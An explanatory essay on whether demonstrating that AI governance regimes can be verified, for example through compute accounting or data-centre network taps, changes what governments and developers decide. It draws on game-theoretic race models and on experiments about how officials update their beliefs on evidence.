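# Whether showing that an AI governance regime is feasible changes what developers and regulators decide

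## What it means to show that an AI governance regime is feasible

An AI governance regime is a set of rules for developing or using artificial intelligence, together with the monitoring and penalties that enforce them. Some regimes are already law, while others are only proposals. The most ambitious proposals would limit how far or how fast companies and countries develop their most capable systems. People who make such proposals spend much of their effort on feasibility demonstrations, which try to show that the regime could work. A demonstration can be a written design, a proof of a result about the design, a working piece of the equipment or a trial. The people who produce these demonstrations expect developers and governments to be more willing to adopt a regime once they have seen one that works.

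Researchers who work on verification (checking whether another party keeps to a rule without relying on its word) state this expectation most openly. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, says that the political feasibility of international AI agreements "can hinge on their verifiability", and that showing verification to be feasible may be "crucial to unlocking" them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) had already called effective verification a possible "catalyst for international agreements". *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) is more guarded, saying that verification could widen the scope for cooperation between the two countries.

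Naci Cankaya, who works on hardware for checking what data centres do and wants it built quickly, reported on a Berkeley workshop in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*. About 40 people met there to plan verification tools for future AI treaties. They reached no clear consensus on whether finished, well-tested tools would change what political leaders decide. Cankaya noted that the most common argument for racing ahead is fear of what rivals are doing, which verification addresses directly. But he also noted that nations currently judge the race worth the risk, and that "it is not expected that the possibility of verification alone tips the scale". He still thinks the work is worth doing early, so that the tools are ready when leaders agree that the danger is extreme and have little time to act.

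The two camps disagree fairly little. Harack and colleagues also write that their optimistic predictions depend on political will. The camps still dispute whether a demonstration can help create that will or is useful only once it exists.

### Technical, incentive and political feasibility

"Feasible" has several meanings when applied to an AI governance regime, such as a cap on large training runs. Training is the computation that turns data into an AI model. Larger runs have tended to produce more capable models, so limiting the computation in any one run is a rough way to limit capability. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have proposed an agreement in which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of training.

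The cap is technically feasible if the tools it needs exist, or if engineers can build them at a known cost and reliability. One method that Scher and Thiergart describe is compute accounting. A data centre keeps a register of what its chips have done, a verifier confirms as many of the entries as possible, and the chip-hours left unexplained must be too few for a forbidden run. In an invented example, a forbidden run takes at least a million chip-hours, and a site with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million in a 30-day month. If inspectors confirm 95 per cent of the site's chip-hours, the remaining 360,000 are too few for a forbidden run. But three such sites working together have 1.08 million unexplained chip-hours, which is enough. Developers can already spread one run over several data centres, and better algorithms keep reducing the size of the run that a given capability requires. Scher and Thiergart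 conclude that verifying such a cap "appears difficult". Harack and colleagues consider rules on data-centre computation in general. They judge that nobody could verify such rules today, but that five years of serious effort would probably be enough.

Incentive feasibility requires that those bound by the cap do better by joining and complying than by staying out or cheating. Suppose a country would gain *G* by cheating, inspectors would catch it with probability *q*, and it would lose *L* if caught. If it keeps the gain either way, complying is the better choice only when *qL* is greater than *G*. Better tools raise *q* but not *L*, and without a penalty, cheating is worthwhile even if detection is perfect. This is why Harack and colleagues hold that agreements need enforcement as well as verification. The inequality also doesn't cover the choice to join, because a country that expects to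 win the race may prefer racing to a cap that everybody obeys. Companies face a similar problem. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described developers who increasingly agree that they may soon need to slow down, but none of whom is in a position to do so alone.

A regime is politically feasible when enough of the people who could block it would accept it. In November 2026 President Trump declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, his administration's word for AI, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. A president who holds to that position will refuse a training cap however good the inspectors' equipment is.

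A regime can also be politically feasible but lack most other kinds of feasibility. States adopted the Biological Weapons Convention even though it has no verification protocol, partly because, according to Harack and colleagues, the great powers thought secret violations were unlikely to seriously threaten them. Governments could also bring a cap on AI training into force without a verification protocol, but nobody would know who was complying.

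Technical work can sometimes change the politics of AI governance. An inspector who counts the chips at a military site also learns where they are, and governments resist inspection for that reason. Equipment that confirms compliance while revealing less removes that objection, but it will not persuade someone who opposes any limit on AI. Whether technical work changes a decision therefore depends largely on which obstacle is holding the decision back. *The key bottleneck for effective AI governance*, an essay written in response to the events of 2026, argues that this obstacle is close to the technical side, because policymakers struggle to know which rules would be technically plausible and researchers do not learn which tools lawmakers need. That may well be true of many officials, but the essay gives no example of a government that wanted a rule but shelved it for this reason.

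### A ladder of demonstrations

Demonstrations differ in strength as well as in subject. One useful ranking, from weakest to strongest, is an argument in principle, a theorem, a laboratory prototype, a pilot under real conditions, and a regime already operating in one company or country.

The most basic way to show feasibility is an argument in principle, which removes the suspicion that a regime is impossible or absurdly expensive, but not the doubt about problems its author failed to think of. Cankaya makes such an argument in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* about taps, devices that sit on a cable and record the traffic passing through it. He considers them "likely viable", and estimates that taps on the links between a data centre and the outside world would cost less than 0.01 per cent of the cost of the data centre. Traffic inside the building is harder to tap,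 and he expects that doing so would need a gradual introduction.

A proof shows that a conclusion follows from stated assumptions, not that those assumptions hold in practice. Game theorists have proved, for instance, that players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma can sustain cooperation if they are patient enough and can detect and punish cheating. Harack and colleagues rely on this result, but it doesn't establish whether real governments are that patient or can detect cheating that well. Cryptography has the same limit. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes taps that compute a hash of all data entering and leaving a cluster of AI chips. A hash is a short fingerprint that, in practice, nobody can reproduce from different data, so an auditor can later ask for the original data and check that it matches. This lets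 the auditor detect substituted data, but not data sent through a cable that was left untapped, whether by mistake or on purpose.

A good prototype shows whether the parts work together physically, but it may still differ from the device a treaty would need. Participants at the Berkeley workshop faced this problem when choosing components for a demonstration tap. Network cards with their own processors are easier to experiment with, while chips with reconfigurable circuits offer better security. A team that chooses the network cards may show that the device works without testing its security, which a hostile state would attack first.

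Pilots test feasibility with real organisations that have secrets to protect. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes one that the nonprofit OpenMined ran with Anthropic, a developer of frontier models (the most capable of their time), and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The partners inspected each other's code and then ran it on private data from several organisations, none of which had to reveal its data. Harack thinks that companies and oversight bodies could use the approach at scale today. The pilot is good evidence that institutions with something to protect can use these tools together, but weak evidence about adversaries, since all the participants were willing. Harack also warns that the underlying technology, commercial hardware that keeps data hidden during computation, was not designed to withstand a determined attack by a great power.

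A lack of precise standards can also keep a pilot from becoming law. In a talk, *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, Onni Aarne of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy pointed out that much of the technology exists, but that without such standards a government cannot mandate it and negotiators cannot write it into an agreement.

Only a regime in operation, not a trial, can settle what the rules cost from month to month and whether officials will apply them. Fortune (2026) reported that by July 2026 export controls had kept two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, out of use for several weeks, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials examined its capabilities. These cases are evidence that a government can hold back a frontier model, but they concern release, not training, which happens earlier and out of public view.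 They also give a rival government no reason to infer that it would gain by imposing the same limits on its own companies.

A stronger demonstration of feasibility is more useful only to someone who had the doubt it removes. The OpenMined pilot is a strong demonstration of technical feasibility but a very weak one of incentive feasibility, because none of the participants had a strong reason to cheat.

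### What counts as a changed decision

Adopting a regime means putting it into force, which is more than praising it, paying for research on it or promising it. Neither of two US-China developments in the autumn of 2026 counts as adoption, though both could be mistaken for it. In September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed an emergency mechanism through which each country would notify the other of serious AI incidents, but it was still not operational in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). After Trump met Xi Jinping in November, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but VOA noted that no written statement from the talks contains the agreement.

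Even when a government would have adopted a rule anyway, a demonstration can change how soon it does so, how strict the rule is, or what form it takes. For example, a government already set on a training cap might extend it to smaller data centres after seeing that network taps work, or might replace visiting inspectors with sealed equipment. Some of these changes may disappoint the people who built the demonstration, since a cheap tool for a narrow purpose lets a government pass a narrow rule where it might have passed a broad one.

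Any of these changes has to be measured as the difference between the decision a government made after the demonstration and the decision it would have made at the same time without it. The second decision cannot be observed. The best available substitutes are comparisons between officials who saw the evidence and officials who by chance did not, or between governments that had the same tools and decided differently. The fact that a government adopted a regime after a demonstration does not show that it would have decided differently without one.

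A demonstration of feasibility can seem to cause a decision when a third factor caused both. Axios traced the momentum for a slowdown in mid-2026 to a summer of unsettling leaps in AI capabilities, and such leaps also give engineers a reason to build verification tools. If a training cap followed, the tools would have come before it but might have contributed nothing to it.

The wish to regulate can also lead to a demonstration of feasibility. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, initiated the Berkeley workshop because it wanted verification ready for a treaty. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter about deliberately limiting how fast the most capable AI systems advance. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to do this and, as Fortune reported, asked the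 US government to support an international effort to develop them. If the US government paid for such tools and later adopted a pacing regime, the wish to regulate would have produced the demonstration. The demonstration might still have affected the decision, because a government that wants a rule can drop it when the tools fail, but the order of events would look the same whether or not it did.

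Harack and colleagues write that states did not agree to the Chemical Weapons Convention until they had solved the problem of verification, which took decades. One would expect that sequence if verification was the main obstacle. But they cite a guide to the negotiations from 1990, two years before negotiators finished the text. The guide can support the claim that verification was a sticking point, but not that solving it produced the treaty. The end of the Cold War, just before the treaty, may also have helped.

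The other precedent is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a whole class of ground-launched missiles. Harack and colleagues write that new ways of verifying missiles eventually enabled the treaty. Their claim and Scher and Thiergart's remark about a catalyst both rest on Toivanen's *The Significance of Strategic Foresight in Verification Technologies* (2017), but Toivanen's finding is more qualified. Engineers had developed the verification methods before the subject came up in the talks, and the methods had an important effect on negotiating positions and the treaty's content, "but only after a period of latency", once certain political shifts had occurred. The case gives little support to the idea that a demonstration moves an unwilling government. It fits better with the idea that early technical work affects when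 a treaty is signed and what it contains. If the engineers had begun only when the politics changed, the two governments might have signed later or agreed to weaker inspections.

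## When learning that a rule is feasible can change a decision

Suppose a government is deciding whether to cap training runs. Let *q* now stand for the government's estimate of the probability that the cap would work, *B* for the benefit if it works, and *C* for the cost of adopting it, which the government incurs either way. Adopting the cap is worthwhile when *qB* is greater than *C*, which means *q* must be above the threshold *C*/*B*. A successful demonstration can raise *q*, but it changes the decision only if it moves *q* from below the threshold to above it.

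Suppose the government starts with *q* at 0.3, and engineers then build a prototype of the inspection equipment. If the cap is workable, the prototype succeeds with probability 0.9. If the cap is unworkable, the prototype still succeeds with probability 0.3, because laboratory conditions are easier than real ones. Out of 100 such cases, the cap is workable in 30, and the prototype succeeds in 27 of those. It also succeeds in 21 of the 70 cases where the cap is unworkable. The cap is therefore workable in 27 of the 48 cases where the prototype succeeds, so a success raises *q* to about 0.56. The cap is workable in 3 of the 52 cases where the prototype fails, so a failure lowers *q* to about 0.06.

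If the benefit is 100, the government's decision depends on the cost as follows.

| Cost of the cap | No prototype | Prototype succeeds | Prototype fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Adopt | Adopt | Refuse |
| 40 | Refuse | Adopt | Refuse |
| 60 | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

A successful prototype changes the decision only when the cost is between 30 and about 56. At a cost of 20, the government would have adopted the cap anyway, so only a failed prototype could change its decision.

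The same figures give the most that a government should pay for the prototype. If the rule costs 40, a government without a prototype refuses it and gains nothing. With a prototype, it adopts the rule in 48 cases out of 100 and gains an average of about 16 in those cases, so the prototype is worth about 7.8. If the rule costs 60, the prototype is worth nothing, since no result would change the decision. A government that still pays for one must want it for another reason, such as delaying the decision or preparing for a change in costs.

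Passing a more demanding test is stronger evidence that the cap is workable. If an unworkable cap would pass only one time in ten, a success raises *q* to about 0.79, and the government adopts even at a cost of 60. The OpenMined pilot was an easy test because its participants were willing, so its success should barely change the mind of a government worried about cheating.

### When something else is the obstacle

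The probability *q* can depend on several requirements. Suppose the cap works only if the equipment works and the penalties deter cheating. The government thinks the first is 80 per cent likely and the second 37.5 per cent likely. If the two are independent, *q* is again 0.3. Even if engineers proved that the equipment works, *q* would rise only to 0.375, and at a cost of 40 the government would still refuse. Proof that the penalties would deter cheating would raise *q* to 0.8 and change the decision.

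A government may also reject the cap for reasons unrelated to *q*. One that puts the cap's benefit at 35 and its cost at 40 would refuse even if it were certain that the cap would work. It would accept only if it changed its view of the danger or the cost.

Prototypes can help with the cost, since they replace a guess with a price. But people may not believe the price. *Preferences for Prevention* (2023) reports an experiment on how much people will spend to prevent disasters, in which participants' payments depended on their choices. The participants assumed that preventing a costlier disaster would cost more, even when the experimenters explicitly told them otherwise. They failed to prevent small disasters and overpaid to prevent large ones when cheap remedies were available. If officials think the same way, convincing them that AI is more dangerous may also convince them that controlling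 it is more expensive, and the ratio of cost to benefit may hardly change.

### When the decision depends on a rival

A government considering a cap on its own developers also has to guess what other governments will do. Suppose two governments each choose between restraint and racing, with these payoffs to either of them:

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

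This is an assurance game, which some writers call a trust dilemma. Each government prefers restraint if the other restrains, but would rather race than be the only one restraining. If the rival restrains with probability *p*, restraint brings 4*p* on average and racing brings 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Restraint is therefore better only when *p* is greater than two thirds. If each government thinks the other is as likely to race as to restrain, both race and get 2, although both would have got 4 by restraining.

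In this game, a demonstration can change a decision by changing what each side expects the other to do. Suppose the first government already believes that the cap can be verified, but suspects that its rival does not and will therefore race. A private briefing on the equipment would not change that suspicion. A public test that both governments watch, each knowing that the other is watching, could raise *p* above two thirds. But it might not, because mutual racing remains stable as long as each side expects it, even if both know that restraint would work.

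Verification can also lower the level of trust a government needs before it will restrain. A government that learns early that its rival is cheating can resume its own work before it has fallen far behind. If early warning raises the payoff for restraining alone from 0 to 1, the critical belief falls from two thirds to one half. A government that put *p* at 0.6 would have raced before and would now restrain, even though it trusts its rival no more than it did.

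Learning that a cap is workable does not change the decision in a prisoner's dilemma. The game in the table becomes one if racing while the rival restrains brings 5 instead of 3. Racing then has the higher payoff whatever the rival does, so even complete confidence in the rival's restraint would not change the choice. Both governments will race even if they accept that a cap is workable and would leave them better off. An expected penalty of 1.5 for racing against a restrained rival would cut the 5 to 3.5 and turn the dilemma back into an assurance game. Repeated dealings can have a similar effect. But the governments have to expect to face the penalty, and knowing that one could be designed is not enough.

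Researchers disagree about which game the United States and China are playing. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that it is an assurance game, in which each country prefers mutual restraint and would race only if it expected the other to. They start from the assumption behind most calls for a race, that superintelligence (here, AI far better than people at nearly every mental task) would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage. If so, a rival would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. A system that could defeat a great power's armed forces would also threaten its makers' survival if they lost control of it, and whoever did control it could dominate their own country. Governments that understood these risks would prefer mutual restraint, so a way to verify it could prevent the race.

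The argument is a good reply to people who hold that assumption, but it depends on how a government judges the risks. A government that thinks it is unlikely to lose control and likely to win might still prefer to race against a rival that had stopped. Katzke and Futerman also expect verification to be practical because a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI and have little connection with the rest of the economy. That looks doubtful in 2026, when the companies building the most capable models also sell them to the public.

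Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, work out which type of game states are playing. In their model, two states each choose whether to pause or race towards superintelligence, and racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of experts. Much depends on how bad losing control of the system would be compared with how good winning safely would be. If both states think losing control is bad enough, both pause. If neither does, both race, and this part of the model includes the prisoner's dilemma. In between, the outcome depends on trust, because both states would rather pause together than race together but each fears being the only one to pause. In another region, the leading state pauses while the one behind races because it sees a chance to overtake.

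Judging by the model, showing that a pause can be verified would help only in a narrow range of cases, and it would be most useful in the region of trust. It is unnecessary where both states would pause anyway, and it does not remove the reason for racing where at least one state prefers to race whatever the other does. Evidence about the danger could move states from one region to another. Roussel and colleagues think the room for a moratorium is limited now but growing, as more people come to see the danger as serious.

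They also find that being sure superintelligence is possible encourages states to race, while moderate uncertainty makes pausing rational in more cases. Demonstrations of what AI can do may therefore weaken the effect of showing that a regime is feasible. Verification could also make a government hurry, if inspections showed it how close its rival was. Roussel and colleagues cite earlier work by Armstrong and others, in which competitors who know too much about each other's progress spend less on safety. This is another reason to prefer equipment that confirms compliance and reveals little else.

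### Waiting for a political opening

A demonstration that persuades nobody at first may still matter years later. The political scientist John Kingdon gave the best-known account of how this happens in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), a study of how the US federal government takes up some proposals and ignores others. According to Mucciaroni's *The garbage can model and the study of the policy-making process*, his evidence came from interviews with more than 240 people involved in making policy, mainly on health and transport.

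Kingdon found that specialists in government, universities and interest groups develop and criticise proposals for years, often before politicians have any interest in them. When a problem becomes pressing and the politics are favourable at the same time, a "policy window" opens, and advocates usually attach a proposal they already have to the problem rather than search for a new one. The window may soon close. Technical feasibility matters mostly before the window opens, because specialists tend to drop ideas that they think would not work in practice. They also tend to drop ideas that cost too much or offend the values of people in the field.

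The threshold model shows why having a prototype ready can be decisive. The government that faced a cost of 60 refused the cap even after a successful prototype. If an accident two years later raises its estimate of the benefit from 100 to 150, the threshold falls from 0.6 to 0.4. Because the prototype already exists, *q* is 0.56 and the government adopts the cap. Without the prototype, *q* would still be 0.3 and the government would refuse. If engineers then needed two years to build one, the opportunity to adopt the cap might have passed by the time they finished. This fits the history of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, where verification methods had their effect only after the politics had shifted.

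If a larger accident raised the benefit to 300, the threshold would fall to 0.2, and the government would adopt the cap without a demonstration, even though it thought the cap had only a 30 per cent chance of working. In a serious crisis, then, earlier technical work may have less influence on whether a government acts than on whether it picks a rule that works.

Kingdon's interviews are good evidence of what insiders believed had helped their proposals, but insiders may overrate the merits of ideas that happened to succeed. His account is also mainly about how proposals get a hearing, and many that do still fail. Signé (2026) treats the failure of proposals already on the agenda as a separate puzzle in the Brookings Institution report *From agenda setting to policy adoption*. Scholars have been extending Kingdon's framework to these later stages, and Zohlnhöfer and Herweg count this work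 among the important advances of the past decade in *Alive and Kicking at 40*. A proposal that survives among specialists has a chance of adoption, but a government can still reject it for reasons unrelated to feasibility.

### Losing an excuse

A politician may also call a rule infeasible without believing it, because they dislike the rule for another reason, such as its cost to a favoured industry. A demonstration that the rule is feasible can take away that excuse, so the politician has to either adopt the rule or defend the real objection in public.

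Let *R* be the political damage from refusing a rule that everybody knows is workable. Adopting is now the better choice when *qB* + *R* is greater than *C*. When *C* is 60, *qB* after the successful prototype is just under 4 too low for the government to adopt. If voters or allies would punish an open refusal enough to make *R* equal 5, the government adopts. A demonstration can therefore change a decision even when the evidence alone was too weak to do so. But this requires an audience that wants the rule and will remember who refused it. If nobody would punish a refusal, the government never needed the excuse that the rule was unworkable, and losing that excuse doesn't add pressure to adopt.

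The proposal to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe seems to have part of such an audience. Roussel and colleagues cite polling in which 64 per cent of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable, and they write that most criticism of the proposal concerns feasibility. But the critics usually mean incentive feasibility. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, objected that a moratorium by one country would give China an enormous advantage. It pointed to the Chinese company Alibaba, whose chief executive had just announced a plan to pursue superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. A working network tap does not answer that objection, but a public Chinese commitment to accept inspections would come much closer to doing so.

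Opponents can also change their argument. Someone who said that a cap was impossible to verify may say, once the equipment works, that it would be too expensive or would expose military secrets. Sometimes the new objection is sound, and the person didn't raise it earlier because the first seemed sufficient. But if a critic raises a new objection every time someone answers the last one, doubts about feasibility were probably not holding the decision back.

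### Remedies that people dislike

The threshold model treats the benefit of a rule and its chance of working as separate, but psychologists have found signs that people do not keep them apart. In *Solution Aversion*, Campbell and Kay (2014) proposed that people sometimes deny a problem because they dislike what they would have to do about it. They tested the idea in four studies, the first three of which examined why Republicans in the United States were more sceptical than Democrats about environmental science.

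In one experiment, participants all considered the same scientific forecast of global warming. Some were shown a remedy that relied on taxes or government regulation, and others a free-market remedy. According to IFLScience, a popular science site, 22 per cent of Republicans accepted that the world would warm as much as forecast when the remedy was regulation, against 55 per cent when it was the free market. The fourth study found a similar pattern on the other side of politics, with supporters of gun control tending to play down violent crime when the proposed remedy was to relax gun laws.

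A difference of 33 percentage points is very large for a change of wording, and there are reasons to doubt that it would be as large elsewhere. Campbell and Kay themselves said that larger samples and more specific methods would give a clearer picture, according to their university's news service (Duke Today, 2014). *Not My Pandemic* (2021), a study of COVID-19 by researchers from Texas Tech University and the University at Buffalo, partly supports the theory. In September 2020, the researchers showed 438 Americans a one-minute video that stressed either government regulation or market competition as the way out of the pandemic, then asked how many people would die by the end of the year. Conservatives gave higher estimates after the market video, as solution aversion predicts, but only when the question assumed that people would follow public health guidelines. When it assumed that they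 would not, political ideology made no clear difference to the video's effect, although support for free markets did.

Wider research on how messages affect climate opinion gives more cause for caution. *Systematic review raises doubts about the effectiveness of framing* found that most experiments report significant effects but that few researchers publish their data. When the reviewers reanalysed some of the studies, differences between parties were often not robust. An apparent party difference may be due to something correlated with party, such as age or religion. A related finding, that appeals to conservative values persuade conservatives on environmental issues, replicated poorly in a 2026 study by Voit and colleagues, according to FORRT's *Red, white, and blue enough to be green*, an entry in a public record of replications.

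Surveys cannot settle the question either. Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman (2018) found that Americans who believed more strongly in climate change were more likely to support climate policy, whatever their party. They pointed out that belief may lead to support, but that opposing a policy may also lead people to doubt the problem it addresses. Individual cases are consistent with the theory. Josiah Neeley, an analyst at the free-market R Street Institute, says in the institute's *Why these conservatives changed their minds on climate change* that conservatives are sceptical mostly because they fear what the solution might be. He had once doubted that anything reasonable could be done about climate change, but changed his mind as he did more research.

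In AI governance, a demonstration could backfire by making an unwelcome rule seem closer. An official who dislikes international inspection can ignore a training cap while it looks impossible. Once it looks possible, the official has a motive to decide that the danger was exaggerated. Suppose the successful prototype raises *q* to 0.56, but this motive lowers the official's estimate of the benefit from 100 to 60. The expected benefit is then about 34, less than the cost of 40, so the official would reject the cap despite believing the prototype's result.

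This is an extrapolation, because Campbell and Kay varied how welcome the remedy was and did not test what happens when a disliked remedy turns out to be workable. Their participants were also not officials with a decision to make, and field experiments on officials are a better guide to how officials decide. An older pair of experiments by Feinberg and Willer came closer to varying feasibility. Among people who strongly believed that the world is just, dire warnings about climate change reduced scepticism when the message presented the problem as solvable and increased it when the message did not. This result would favour showing that a remedy exists. But Willer, Abeles and colleagues (2021), in *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change*, judged the original studies too small to give a reliable answer and proposed replications with 6,860 participants in all.

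Making a remedy more welcome can also make people less worried about the problem. *Private sector action may be linchpin to conservative support on climate change*, an article from the University of Michigan's Ford School of Public Policy, describes an experiment in which Americans read about what companies were doing to limit climate change. This made conservatives and moderates more supportive of action, but it also made them less concerned about the problem, which reduced their support for government policies. The two effects cancelled out. Similarly, if a frontier developer showed that its voluntary safeguards worked, legislators might have better evidence that a law requiring such safeguards was feasible but less reason to think they needed one.

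## Experiments on whether evidence changes what officials do

Most participants in the experiments on disliked remedies were members of the public who had no decision to make. Other researchers have given evidence to officials who run public programmes and recorded what the officials then believed, what they said they would choose, or what they did. Only what they did can count as adoption, and it is also the hardest of the three to observe. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) describes the research on adoption as limited.

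### What officials believe

*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments run with Brazil's National Confederation of Municipalities, an association of local governments. The first, on beliefs, involved 764 officials, mostly mayors, from 579 municipalities. Each official estimated how much a programme for young children would raise test scores in their own municipality. They could then bid for the result of a real trial of such a programme, using tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States. The average bid was worth about $36.

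Officials who saw a trial's result revised their estimates, on average, about a third of the way towards it, although about a quarter of them made no revision. Those whose opinion of the programme improved also bid more for practical advice on setting one up. Officials gave larger trials more weight than smaller ones, but not as much more as the difference in size justified. A trial in Colombia had nearly 11 times as many participants as one in Jamaica. Under standard assumptions, it deserved about 11 times as much weight relative to what an official already believed, but officials gave it 1.8 times as much.

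Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, studied government officials, aid-agency staff and researchers at workshops and offices of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. Participants assigned probabilities to the possible effects of a programme, such as free school meals, then assigned them again after seeing a new result. Vivalt and Coville randomly varied whether the result was better or worse than the participant had expected, and how wide its margin of error was.

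Participants changed their beliefs more in response to good news than to bad news. They also seemed to pay too little attention to the margin of error, though the evidence for this is weaker. Together, the two biases could lead someone to expect an effect almost 10 per cent larger than the evidence warranted, and to be too sure of it. Hjort and colleagues tested Brazilian officials for the same bias towards good news and did not find it, so the bias may not be general.

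If officials have these biases, a prototype could persuade them too easily. In the earlier example, a success should raise a government's confidence in a training cap only to 0.56. An official who forgets that a prototype can succeed even when the cap is unworkable may become much more confident than that and adopt a cap that the evidence does not support. Vivalt and Coville found that people took more account of precision when they saw the size of a study instead of an equivalent margin of error. For inspection equipment, a similar approach might be to report how many teams tried to defeat it and how many succeeded.

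### What officials say they would choose

A change in belief may not have much effect on what an official is willing to pay for or recommend. Toma and Bell (2022), in *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact*, asked US government officials to value public programmes. According to DellaVigna and colleagues, the sample was 192 employees of 22 federal agencies, and the programmes were hypothetical. The officials' valuations had an elasticity of 0.33, meaning they valued a programme with 1 per cent more impact only about 0.33 per cent more. If that elasticity held for larger differences, they would value a programme with twice the impact only about 26 per cent more.

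Toma and Bell then tried two aids. One showed programmes side by side, and the other combined several features of a programme's impact into one number. The aids raised the elasticity by 0.20, so that doubling a programme's impact would add about 44 per cent to the value officials placed on it. According to the World Bank's *How sensitive are policymakers to impact?*, officials who reported more experience with evaluation were no more sensitive to impact than others. An official who sees a single report on a network tap may therefore struggle to judge how much it matters. A comparison with other ways of checking a data centre could be more useful than further detail about the tap.

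*What policymakers want* (Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos, 2026) reports a November 2025 experiment on how officials weigh feasibility against other considerations. The researchers showed 1,713 US local officials descriptions of two hypothetical programmes side by side, on housing, criminal justice or employee wellbeing, and asked which, if either, they would recommend. The descriptions covered 15 features, including the programme's effect, its cost, the quality of the evidence, the local politics and the ease of carrying it out. Because the researchers varied the features at random, they could estimate how much each one mattered.

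Officials were 28 percentage points more likely to recommend a programme with a large effect than one with no effect. Favourable politics added 8.9 points over unfavourable politics. Being able to use existing staff, budgets or schemes added 5.4 points, and a low cost added 5.7 points over a high one. The quality of the evidence made little difference. A randomised experiment added only 2.2 points over a focus group, a difference that could be due to chance. Officials also rated programmes with large effects as more rigorously tested, even when the descriptions were otherwise identical.

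Few of the respondents resembled the people who would decide on an AI regime. Only 2.5 per cent held elected office, and fewer than 1 per cent of the officials the researchers emailed took part. The respondents also did not have to fund their choices or defend them to a council.

### What officials do

In the second Brazilian experiment, Hjort and colleagues measured whether a policy was in force. At a 2016 convention for incoming mayors, they invited 881 randomly chosen mayors to a 45-minute session on raising local tax revenue and left 937 others uninvited. The presenter recommended letters reminding people to pay their taxes, described trials in which such letters had increased payments, and showed an example. Each mayor left with a printed summary. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited phoned the municipalities and asked whether they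 sent reminders.

In the control group, 32 per cent of municipalities used reminders. Attending the session raised that share by about 10 percentage points. If the mayors who attended were otherwise like the rest, about 58 of every 100 still did not use reminders after hearing the evidence.

The estimate is imprecise, and effects from about zero to 21 points are reasonably consistent with the data (the 95 per cent confidence interval). It also applies only to mayors who chose to attend. Because only 38 per cent of those invited did, the average effect of an invitation was about 4 points.

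It is also unclear which part of the session changed the mayors' decisions. Over a year later, mayors and their tax officials both had more accurate beliefs about reminder letters, which suggests that the research mattered. If the session had simply made mayors care more about tax collection, it might also have led municipalities to use financial incentives for taxpayers, another common policy, but it did not. Still, Hjort and colleagues could not rule out that a recommendation without evidence would have worked as well. The mayors had also seen a letter they could copy, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of learning that a policy works from the effect of receiving a letter ready to use.

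The US cities that DellaVigna and colleagues studied had tested the policies themselves, which gave them much better evidence than a talk. Between 2015 and 2019, 30 cities ran 73 randomised trials with the North American office of the Behavioural Insights Team, an organisation that applies psychology to public services. In a typical trial, a city department sent some residents a redesigned letter or email, such as a reminder to pay an overdue fine, and compared their response with that of other residents. City staff had helped design the messages and had already dealt with legal and political objections. Each trial therefore showed that the department could send the message and measured whether it worked.

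In March 2021, DellaVigna and colleagues began asking the departments whether they had used the new messages since the trials. The departments had used them after 20 of the 73 trials, or 27 per cent. The strength of the evidence made little difference. Cities adopted 30 per cent of the messages that had produced a statistically significant improvement (one too large to be easily explained by chance) and 25 per cent of the others. Adoption rose from 17 per cent in the third of trials with the smallest effects to 38 per cent in the third with the largest, but with so few trials that difference could be due to chance.

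Fit with existing routines mattered far more. When a trial had changed a message the city was already sending, the city kept the new version in 14 of 21 cases. When the message was new, the city kept using it in only 6 of 52 cases, a difference of 55 percentage points. DellaVigna and colleagues had asked 118 people, mostly researchers, to predict this difference, and their average guess was 11 points.

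The published percentages imply the following adoption counts.

| | Significant improvement | No significant improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Changed an existing message | 9 of 10 | 5 of 11 |
| Introduced a new message | 1 of 23 | 5 of 29 |

Good evidence seems to have influenced what cities did when they already sent a message routinely. When the message was new, cities dropped all but one of the 23 that had clearly worked. The numbers in each group are small, and cities were not randomly assigned to change an old message or introduce a new one, so the departments may have differed in some other way. DellaVigna and colleagues tested several explanations for the gap in adoption. It was about as wide for electronic messages, which cost almost nothing to send, as for printed ones. It was also as wide between trials in the same city, so differences in how well cities are run cannot be the whole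 explanation.

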